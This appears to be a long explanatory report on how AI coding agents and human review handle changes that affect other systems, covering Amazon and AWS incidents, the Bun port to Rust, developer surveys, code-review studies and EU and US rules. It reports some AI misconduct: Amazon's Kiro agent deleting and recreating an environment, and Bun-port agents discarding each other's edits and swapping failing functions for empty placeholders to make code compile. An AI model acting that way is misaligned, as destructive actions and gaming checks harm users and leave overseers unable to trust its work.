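The same thing could happen in the invented shop. Suppose a two-year-old wiki page lists invoicing as the only program that uses "amount", but fraud scoring and the nightly report have since started using it too. An engineer asks an AI tool who uses the field, and it answers "invoicing" without mentioning the age of the page. The engineer warns the invoicing team and releases the change, which breaks the other two programs. A better model could have compared the page with recent call logs, if it had access to them. A company that gives its agents more documents also has to keep those documents up to date, or at least show the agents how old they are.

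The public accounts don't establish which system the engineer changed, how the failure spread, or whether this incident was the six-hour outage. The case is reasonable evidence that outdated records can mislead an engineer through an AI tool, but outsiders can't judge from it whether anyone could have foreseen the damage.

Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. According to the Financial Times, several engineers said the cuts left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon disputes this. If the cuts did contribute, one reason might be that the people who knew which documents were wrong had left, as Naur would have argued.

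### The reported sign-off rule

According to the same briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents this as a new requirement. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. The Financial Times' wording doesn't make clear whether the rule was new, so the note may have repeated an existing one.

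Amazon seems to have tightened its release process more generally. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. During the reset, engineers reportedly had to get two reviews of each change and document it before release. If these requirements applied whether or not AI was involved, they would be consistent with Amazon's denial.

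Judging how well sign-off works in general would take studies of code review. In the wiki incident, sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineer had known that the advice was out of date or had checked it against a more recent source.

### The Kiro incident at AWS

An earlier dispute concerned a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the program ran. GeekWire notes that the report relied on four people familiar with the matter. In its published reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls.

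| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A brief interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Kiro's part | It deleted and recreated the environment | The reply doesn't confirm or deny this |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without human intervention | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
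| A second AWS incident | AI tools were involved in one | "Entirely false" |

An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement was partly about which division the incident belonged to.

The two explanations of the December incident describe different steps in the same sequence of events. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an aggregator's summary of another article, reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people but had its operator's permissions, which allowed more access than expected. If that is right, the interruption required both the agent's choice to delete the environment and the permission to do so.

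Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says. But an agent can choose to delete an environment to solve a much smaller problem, whereas an ordinary script deletes one only if somebody wrote that command. Permissions that are acceptable for a careful engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent. Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for production access. Another option is to limit the agent's actions. Cai and colleagues restricted a model to five kinds of repair, none of which was deletion.

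Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a case in which the reported damage was to the service the agent was working on, so the case is weak evidence about effects on other services. The article also reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, so many incidents would involve Kiro even if it were no riskier than other tools.

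### The AWS outage of October 2025

Engadget reports that a much larger AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services, and that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software. AWS's summary of the event traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, a directory that translates names into the network addresses of machines. One AWS program regularly produced a new plan, which was a list of addresses to enter in the directory. Several copies of a second program applied these plans independently, so that the others could continue if one failed. The outage began with an unlucky sequence:

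1. One copy was unusually slow and was still applying an old plan.
2. Another copy finished applying a much newer plan and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow copy replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked earlier that its plan was current, but by now that check was out of date.
4. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address for DynamoDB in that region.

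Programs could no longer find the DynamoDB database. AWS's system for starting new virtual machines also depended on DynamoDB and took many hours longer to recover.

The copies had a sensible purpose, and each step was harmless by itself. The fault appeared only when two steps overlapped in a particular way, much as two simultaneous changes can conflict. A list of dependencies would have shown that the virtual-machine system used DynamoDB, but not that the directory entry could become empty.

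AWS didn't attribute this outage to AI-written code. The failures Seedat describes at RevenueCat in November 2022 and Datadog in March 2023 happened before companies used coding agents widely, so engineers were already missing effects across systems. A failure after an AI-assisted change doesn't by itself show that AI made it more likely, because the company would have had some failures anyway.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

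The best-known successful case is the port of Bun from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its command-line program has over 22 million downloads a month, and other software, including Anthropic's Claude Code, depends on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised the translation of 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude Fable 5.

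He wanted to change languages because many of Bun's crashes came from memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors, while Zig leaves more of the checking to programmers. The port had four main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents also produced a table of how long each piece of data had to remain in memory.
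2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked only for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections.
3. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They ran Bun's tests and repaired the code until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it.

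The agents needed supervision, particularly at the start. Within two minutes of the first full run, they began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's edits in the shared repository. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some swapped the functions that caused errors for empty placeholders. He dealt with such problems by changing the instructions for all the agents, then letting them continue.

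### How Sumner checked the port

Nobody could have read the whole result carefully in that time. The change added more than a million lines, so a person reading ten hours a day would have had to read about 2.5 lines per second. Sumner compared many files side by side with the originals and checked that the reviewing agents were finding real differences. These agents had separate contexts from the agent that wrote the code but ran on the same model, so they may have tended to miss the same errors.

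The test suite was a more independent check. It was written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both versions of Bun. On Linux it had 60,624 tests with almost 1.39 million comparisons, and Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

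After merging the port, the team added 11 rounds of AI security review and a system that continuously feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers, which read files and code. By July, this system had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

### Faults that appeared after the merge

In his July account, Sumner reported 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

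In one case, a line of Bun's Zig code checked an assumption and also added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer is working on it. The whole line always ran in Zig, but the agents translated it with a similar-looking Rust command that the compiler removes from release versions, so the update feature worked in the debugging version but broke in the released one for some projects.

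Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that a later stage should supply the real value. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed.

A third is a good example of Hyrum's law. When reading text in a format that uses two bytes per unit, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end, but the new version crashed. Users could rely on the old behaviour whether or not anyone had promised it, so the team restored it.

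Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines of the original code, which is impressive for such a fast translation. But the figure covers only faults found by early July, when the port was available in Claude Code and in preview versions. The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.1*). That total includes many kinds of bug fixes and compatibility improvements, so it can't be used to update the count of 19 regressions.

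Some evidence comes from outside the Bun team. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the Bun version number 1.4.0 inside his copy of Claude Code in July, when the latest stable release was still 1.3.14. This supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the port in a widely used product. The cloud company Prisma ran the same test program on both versions. The old one passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one stayed below about 118 MiB for 4,096 repetitions. Prisma has an interest in the outcome because it launched a product on the new version, but its result is specific and others can repeat the test.

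The developer Piirainen gives a less favourable account in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, listing a series of missed release dates from 7 July and counting more than 5,000 open pull requests. The delays may have had little to do with the port, because version 1.4 also contained many new features. Still, a company planning a similar project should allow for the months between merging and releasing, as well as the 11 days of translation.

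### A migration at Google

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a migration from 32-bit to 64-bit identifiers in Google's own code. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a growing business eventually runs out of identifiers for things such as customers or advertisements.

The system searched for places in the code that used an identifier, then prompted a language model to make the edits. Over twelve months, three developers carried out 39 such migrations, with 595 changes and 93,574 edits. The model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

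These figures measure how much work the model did, not how many failures followed. The developers estimated the time saving themselves, and no comparison group did the same migrations manually. But the case is more relevant to downstream effects than Bun, because changing an identifier in one place requires matching edits wherever other code stores it. Google searched for those locations with conventional tools, so the model didn't have to guess them. About 29,000 edits still did not come from the model.

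### Why ports are easier than changes in meaning

During a port, the old program shows what the new one should do. If the two give different answers for the same input, there is probably a mistake. A team can generate as many of these comparisons as it likes, and an agent can use each failure to correct its work. Since the behaviour is supposed to stay the same, the team doesn't need a complete list of the programs that depend on it.

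The invented shop's orders service could undergo three different kinds of change:

| Change | What dependents should notice | Use of the old tests | Need to find dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the service into Rust | Nothing | All should still pass | Mainly for behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Use 64-bit order numbers | Numbers that may be larger | Most should still pass, but new tests need larger numbers | Every program that stores or copies the numbers |
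| Switch "amount" to cents | The same field with a different meaning | The tests of "amount" must change | Every program that uses the value |

The first row still depends on how good the tests are. Bun's unusually large test suite missed all 19 regressions, some because they appeared only in release versions or very large projects. Many company services have far fewer tests, and those tests may not cover stored data or speed.

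Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, lists similar conditions for repeating the Bun project. The company needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend money on the model without knowing how well it will work. He concludes that AI speeds up migrations only for projects as well engineered as Bun. One success is too little evidence for that conclusion, but his explanation fits what happened, since Sumner relied on the tests to check far more code than he could read.

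To check the shop's port, a team could replay a month of orders through both versions and investigate every price that differs. After the switch to cents, every price would differ, as intended, so the comparison couldn't reveal that the invoicing system still reads prices as euros.

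## Which decisions engineers keep, and what human review catches

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most developers let agents write and test code but decided for themselves whether a change like the switch to cents should go ahead. However, experiments on code review give little reason to expect that reviewers will notice a change's effects on other systems.

### What developers hand over

In August and September 2026, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks (*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 2026). The table shows nine of the tasks.

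| Task | Only or mainly the human | Both about equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Define what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Define what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Design the agent's environment and safety limits | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Understand the domain or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
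| Judge which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Write code and check it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Carry out mechanical clean-up | 8% | 14% | 78% |

The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents worked in Germany, so the percentages don't describe developers in general.

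A year earlier, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division. The researchers observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others contacted through AI-related projects on GitHub. In the survey, 19 people called agents suitable for writing tests and two called them unsuitable. The counts were 13 and 23 for high-level plans such as architecture, three and eight for deployment infrastructure, and two and 15 for business logic. Nobody thought that agents could replace human decisions. These people were probably keener on AI than most, which makes their reluctance more notable. One of them avoided agents for "boundary-crossing changes across codebases that have to be coordinated", but that was before newer agents completed over half of the tasks in CrossSWE.

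*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft in July 2025. Respondents wanted AI to watch logs, trace failures to their causes and fix known problems, but many wanted a person to approve anything that touched production. They were less open to AI help with system design than with the average task, because they thought AI lacked the knowledge it needed of their products.

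Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analysed written answers from 448 developers. Their numbers of invitations and exclusions match those of the 2025 survey exactly, so their analysis isn't independent evidence. In 74% of 1,535 answers about particular tasks, developers would let AI act only with a person's approval, or would give it an even smaller role. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless somebody stopped it, and in 16% it could act with almost no human involvement. These limits may have changed since. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 89.1% of respondents to a follow-up survey at Microsoft said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit in their daily work.

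How much independence developers give their agents depends more on the developer than on the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 agent users how independently their agents worked in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. If a company leaves this choice to individual engineers, one will probably watch every step of a change that another would hand over entirely.

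### Missing context and answerability

The developers at Microsoft gave two kinds of reason for keeping decisions, though they often mixed them. The first is that AI lacks information the decision depends on. One developer said that deciding to ship something with known limitations takes context and experience that AI can't fully grasp. The second is accountability. Another developer wouldn't delegate the final code review because "my approval puts my name on it". Such a decision weighs people's interests against each other or accepts a risk on their behalf, so someone has to be able to justify it to them and bear the consequences.

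Most important decisions involve both. Neither Microsoft's list of 20 tasks nor the list of 19 in the survey by Ververs and colleagues has a separate entry for interface design or data migration, but we can take examples from the invented shop.

| Decision | Context an agent may lack | What someone has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: give invoicing its own copy of the orders data | Why an earlier team rejected this | Years of extra maintenance for two teams |
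| Interface: change "amount" or add "amount_cents" | Which programs read the field | Making other teams do unplanned work |
| Data migration: convert the old rows to cents | Which rows the canary release already wrote in cents | Altering records that the accountants have approved |
| Incident: stop taking orders while invoices are wrong | Which release caused the fault | Lost sales, or more customers with wrong bills |
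| Release: deploy the day before the accounts close | The unwritten agreement with the accountants | The chance of delaying the accounts |

Better tools can supply what the middle column lists. If somebody writes down the agreement with the accountants, an agent can read it and propose a later date. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can matter, using short Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found every textbook error, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When the right behaviour depended on specialised knowledge, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, and in all five reviews the AI questioned the order of the input instead. The tests are very small, but someone could have put that kind of missing knowledge in the request.

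The survey by Ververs and colleagues suggests that this may already be happening. In 2025, four prominent developers whose articles the researchers analysed decided for themselves which information an agent needed. In the 2026 survey, the average answer was that people and agents shared this task almost equally, while people still clearly made the judgment that a change was ready to ship. We would expect this if tools were removing the first reason and leaving the second, although a comparison between four writers and 171 other people is weak evidence of a trend.

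More information doesn't remove the second reason. Suppose an agent knows every program that reads "amount" and every agreement between the teams. It correctly predicts that a release tonight will send wrong invoices to 40 customers, and that waiting will give the warehouse a week of manual work. That prediction doesn't settle whether the 40 customers should get wrong invoices to spare the warehouse the work. The shop could tell the agent to count each wrong invoice as a loss of 10 euros and choose the cheaper option, but then the important decision is setting that figure. If a customer asks why the shop thought her trouble was worth so little, the person who chose the figure owes her an answer. The agent could write an explanation, but it can't compensate her with its own money or lose its job.

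A person can be responsible for changes without reviewing each one. A shop manager who lets staff give refunds of up to 50 euros without asking is still responsible for that policy. Similarly, a company could let an agent release any change whose predicted cost is below a set limit. Whoever sets the limit needs to know how accurate the predictions are and whom the errors would harm.

The surveys only partly support this distinction. In Ververs and colleagues' sample, users and non-users of agents agreed almost unanimously that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. In the Microsoft data, developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, but accountability didn't clearly predict whether they insisted on final approval. How strongly they identified with the task and enjoyed it predicted this better. Those are good reasons for a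 developer to want to keep a task, but they don't give a company grounds to require a human decision.

### What reviewers notice

Someone approving a change can judge its risk only if they know about it, and many don't have time to look closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

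Experiments suggest that reviewers miss more as a change gets larger. Reviewers usually start at the top of the list of files, which is usually in alphabetical order and not sorted by risk. *First Come First Served* (2022) examined how this affects their attention. In an experiment with 106 participants, bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found than bugs in the last, according to *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026). For example, if reviewers caught 30% of the bugs in the last file, they would catch about 49% of those in the first.

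Some defects become visible only when a reader combines code from several places. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers with a larger working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tend to find more of these "delocalized" defects. This is the closest the review experiments come to downstream effects, which are harder to catch. The reviewers in the experiments had the relevant code in front of them, whereas a reviewer of the switch to cents wouldn't see the job that copies the table.

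Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code seems to make little difference to how they review it. In an earlier study described in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025), participants admitted a bias about supposedly computer-generated code, calling it too complex, but people had written it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read human-written Python files with planted faults, parts of which were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but didn't examine it more closely. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) varied both the author's stated seniority and whether the author had used AI, and only seniority biased the reviewers' ratings.

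These experiments isolate the effect of the label, so they can't show whether people find fewer faults in real AI-written code. Such code may be harder to review for reasons other than its label. AI-written changes at Google were typically much longer than human-written ones, and half of Wu and colleagues' respondents found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

### When an AI reviewer goes first

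A company could have an AI system review each change before a person does. In a controlled experiment with 29 participants, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that developers who started from a ChatGPT review reported a larger number of minor problems. They did not find a larger number of serious ones, save time or feel more confident, according to a summary of the results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that they concentrated on the places the AI review had pointed out and overlooked problems elsewhere.

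A current model would probably flag more of the serious faults, but this could make reviewers even less inclined to look elsewhere. In the shop, an AI review might flag the rounding in the new orders code. The human reviewer might then check the rounding, find it correct and approve the change without finding out which other systems read the field.

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't report it. The human check is then no longer independent of the AI's. If an AI reviewer finds 80% of the faults and the person only checks its list, together they find at most 80%, and the person adds nothing except perhaps the removal of false alarms. Extra approvers, such as the four or so who handle each change at the Royal Bank of Canada, help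 much less if they all start from the same AI summary.

People approve agents' actions as well as their code. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference between the groups. Actions can do damage that never appears in the code. For example, if an agent deletes a database table while testing its edit, the finished pull request may show no sign of the deletion.

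Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. However, the group that didn't know of a problem had only 46 members.

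### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Supervisors get little practice at the work itself, so their skill declines. But they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal operation. Watching is also hard, because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

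She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, and that their successors wouldn't have this experience. Many of today's reviewers are like that first generation. Half of the survey respondents in Huang and colleagues' study had at least ten years of professional experience, and 65 of the 99 called their own expertise important for using agents well. Most of them must have acquired it by writing code themselves. A rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes, like the one in Amazon's briefing note, works only as long as junior engineers can still become good senior ones. One developer at Microsoft feared "errors that eventually no one understands".

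The comparison with industrial plants is weaker for code review, because a plant operator may have only seconds to act, whereas a reviewer can usually take an hour, run tests and ask an agent to explain the code. It applies better to incident response, when customers are waiting and the agent that normally makes repairs has failed. Companies can give engineers practice, such as by having them diagnose some faults without AI.

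Evidence from software is still thin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the comparison between Bainbridge's plants and code review an analogy, and the automation bias study it rates as strong evidence comes from pathology. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, fatigue and skill development among questions that still need controlled studies. It is plausible that reviewers will lose skill, but nobody has shown how quickly, or how many more faults they would miss.

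### Review as a way to inform people

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, and that companies should therefore stop requiring human inspection.

Earlier research by Bacchelli and Bird lists four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. AI reviewers concentrate on the first two. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that more than 95% of their comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand the change and shared what they knew. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. They evidently found the AI suggestions less useful, though that doesn't prove the suggestions were wrong.

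Passing on knowledge matters a great deal for downstream effects. If someone from the data team sees that "amount" is about to change, she can reply that the nightly report reads it, even if she isn't good at finding bugs and hasn't read the new code. She can also object that her team has no time to adapt the report this month, which is a scheduling problem rather than a defect. She has no chance to raise either point if only the orders team and an AI reviewer take part in the approval.

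But this reply doesn't justify reviewing every change line by line. A reviewer who approves 40 changes a day without reading them learns nothing about them. A short notice telling other teams that "amount" will be in cents from Monday would probably spread the important fact better than a pull request that few people open. The notice has to reach the data team, so somebody must know that the team exists or send the notice widely enough to include it. People would soon ignore these notices if they routinely received hundreds about harmless changes.

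### No direct comparison of people and agents

None of these studies gives engineers and agents the same change and compares how many affected services each finds. The review experiments use short pieces of code with no other systems around them. The benchmarks with several repositories test agents on connected systems, but they use the developers' finished work as the reference, so the developers would get a perfect score by definition. Those developers may also have had weeks to work, colleagues to ask, and several failed attempts that don't appear in the final version.

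A fair experiment would give the same changes to agents, engineers from the team and engineers from elsewhere, with the same repositories, logs and time limit. The gap between the two groups of engineers would show how much unwritten local knowledge helps. Researchers could then write that knowledge down, give it to new outsiders and new runs of the agents, and measure how much of the gap closes. Without such a comparison, an agent's low benchmark score isn't evidence that a human reviewer would have found the effects it missed.

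## Responsibility and rules for delegating changes

Two EU laws and one American rule require a company to control its changes or to pay for the damage they cause, but none of them clearly requires a person to approve every change before an agent releases it.

### Change management in EU finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act covers banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. Article 9 requires them to have procedures ensuring that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". The procedures must be based on risk, and management must approve the overall process.

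The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires whoever approves a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. A company must also plan how to abort or recover from a failed change, and must test more critical systems more thoroughly. In an emergency, it can make a change first and approve it afterwards.

These provisions refer to "functions" that approve changes, not to individual people. A bank could therefore argue that software may approve routine changes under a policy its managers have adopted. It is unclear whether a supervisor would accept this, especially if one agent wrote, tested and approved the same change. Having a second run of the same model approve the change might satisfy the wording, but it would serve the purpose less well. The Commission describes that purpose as evaluating changes objectively and avoiding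 conflicts of interest, and two runs of a model can easily make the same mistake.

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, applies the same rules to human-written and machine-generated code, according to its non-binding guidance *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025). BaFin sees a special difficulty in generated code that calls AI functions the user doesn't know about. Static analysis can find such calls, and BaFin suggests deeper reviews of quality and comprehensibility for additional safety. A summary by the law firm Jones Day, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), also lists hidden dependencies among the risks of AI-assisted code.

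The Act's rules on dependencies may be harder to meet than its rules on approval. Financial companies must map the links between their systems and update their inventories after every major change. All but the smallest must also assess the risk of each major change. A bank without proper records of which teams use its services, a gap often reported in the interviews by Lercher and colleagues, would have a legal problem even if it used no AI. After a significant change, central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, must also stress-test their systems and, where appropriate, involve users and other institutions connected to them.

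Companies must also be able to identify who did what in their systems, and limit access to what each task requires. According to Briefly, Amazon's Kiro worked with its operator's full permissions. A bank that let an agent do the same might have trouble showing that it met these rules.

The Act places ultimate responsibility on the company's management body, usually its board, which also decides how much risk the company will tolerate. Under a separate EU regulation, subcontracting can't reduce this responsibility. That regulation isn't about AI, but delegating work to an AI agent presumably doesn't reduce the board's responsibility either.

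### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive regulates who pays for damage but has no rules on how companies approve changes. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must adopt it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

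The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that customers use over a network. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. The definition of a manufacturer covers anyone who develops a product or has somebody else develop it, so a company is probably still liable when an agent wrote the code.

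Suppose a company sells smart thermostats, and an agent switches the temperature in its cloud service from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The service now records a room at 10°C as 50. The heating controller treats this as 50°C and turns the heating off, and the pipes freeze and burst. The owner could claim for the damage to the house. The company couldn't defend itself by proving that the thermostat worked when it was sold, because the company still controls the updates. If another company makes the controller, that company might be liable too, since a court must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products on the controller.

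A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but careful human review is not a defence. The standard is objective, so a company probably couldn't escape liability by showing that its own team had never heard of the controller. Good records still matter, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so.

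The directive doesn't cover many of the downstream effects in the invented shop. A customer who pays 4,990 euros for a lamp has lost only money. She hasn't been injured or had property damaged or private data lost, so she would have to rely on her contract or on consumer law. The corrupted sales report isn't covered either, because the directive excludes data used professionally.

### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

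The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010. It requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset limits. A broker's chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't mention approval of individual software changes.

The SEC first enforced its market access rule against the trading firm Knight Capital. In the summer of 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders reached that server, the old function sent out a stream of orders. Within about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades and lost more than $460 million.

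In its 2013 order, the SEC objected that no second technician had reviewed the deployment and that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. A regulator can therefore treat a missing review as a failure of control, even under a rule that doesn't require one for each change. But a program that compared the eight servers would have found the one missing the new code at least as reliably as a second technician.

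| | What the company needs | Who answers for it | Human decision on every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Controlled, tested and independently approved changes | Management body | Not explicitly required |
| Product Liability Directive | A product as safe as the public may expect | Manufacturer, even without fault | Not required |
| Market Access Rule | Limits and checks on orders | Broker, with yearly certification by its chief executive | Not required |

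### Three views on who should approve

In Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry says senior staff should review AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. He argues that language models predict text but don't understand causes and can't anticipate real consequences, so a person must. His main example is Amazon's series of outages in March 2026. It supports him only in part, because by Amazon's account an engineer was already involved and followed an AI tool's bad advice. Iwry also cites scores of 42–46% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic coding tasks, but newer models keep raising such scores, so they are a poor basis for a lasting rule. A better argument for his position is that somebody has to answer for the decision, which is true however good the model is.

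*The End of Code Review* takes nearly the opposite view and calls for an end to mandatory human inspection. StrongDM, which sells software for managing access to computer systems, adopted an extreme version of this for its AI team. Under the rules it published in February 2026, people must not write or review code. The team instead writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do with the software, and stores many of them outside the code so that the agents can't write code just to satisfy them. A language model judges whether the software does what the scenarios describe. The team also built imitations of outside services, such as Slack, to run many tests without disturbing the real ones. But an imitation contains only the behaviour its builders knew about, so these tests could easily miss an undocumented dependency.

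Others combine automated checks with some human review, as Meta does by exempting only low-risk changes and Sumner did for the Bun port.

A third view is that approval should depend on how much damage a change could do and whether the company could undo it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave a well-known version of this view in his 2015 letter to shareholders. He wrote that irreversible decisions, which he compared to one-way doors, should be made slowly and carefully, while individuals or small groups can quickly make reversible ones, which he compared to two-way doors. Cai and colleagues built a similar rule into GuardedAct.

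The three views conflict less than they seem to. Iwry asks for review only of changes that matter to the business, and someone who opposes reading every line can still let a person decide whether to release a change the day before the accounts close. The views differ more on how much protection a reviewer adds, which a company can try to estimate.

### When a $100 review is worth its cost

In a hypothetical company, 20 of every 1,000 changes are harmful. Automated checks stop 80% of these, leaving four, and a human reviewer would stop 30% of those four, or 1.2 on average. Each review costs $100 and has a 0.12% chance of preventing a failure.

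In general, review saves money if

*h* × (1 − *c*) × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *h* is the share of changes that are harmful, *c* the share of these that the checks stop, *r* the share of the remainder that a reviewer stops, *L* the loss from a failure and *C* the cost of the review.

| Per change | Failure costs $50,000 | Failure costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | $200 | $20,000 |
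| Expected loss that review prevents | $60 | $6,000 |
| Cost of review | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss that remains after review | $140 | $14,000 |

If a failure costs $50,000, the company spends $100 on review to prevent $60 of loss, so it should let the change through after the automated checks. At $5 million per failure, the review prevents losses worth 60 times its cost. The review breaks even when a failure costs about $83,000.

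The last row of the table matters at least as much for expensive failures. Even after a worthwhile review, each change still carries an expected loss of $14,000, because the reviewer misses 70% of the faults that reach her. A second, fully independent reviewer with the same success rate would reduce that loss by $4,200. Checks that stopped 90% of harmful changes instead of 80% would save $10,000 per change before any review. So a company that makes such changes should do more than require a signature.

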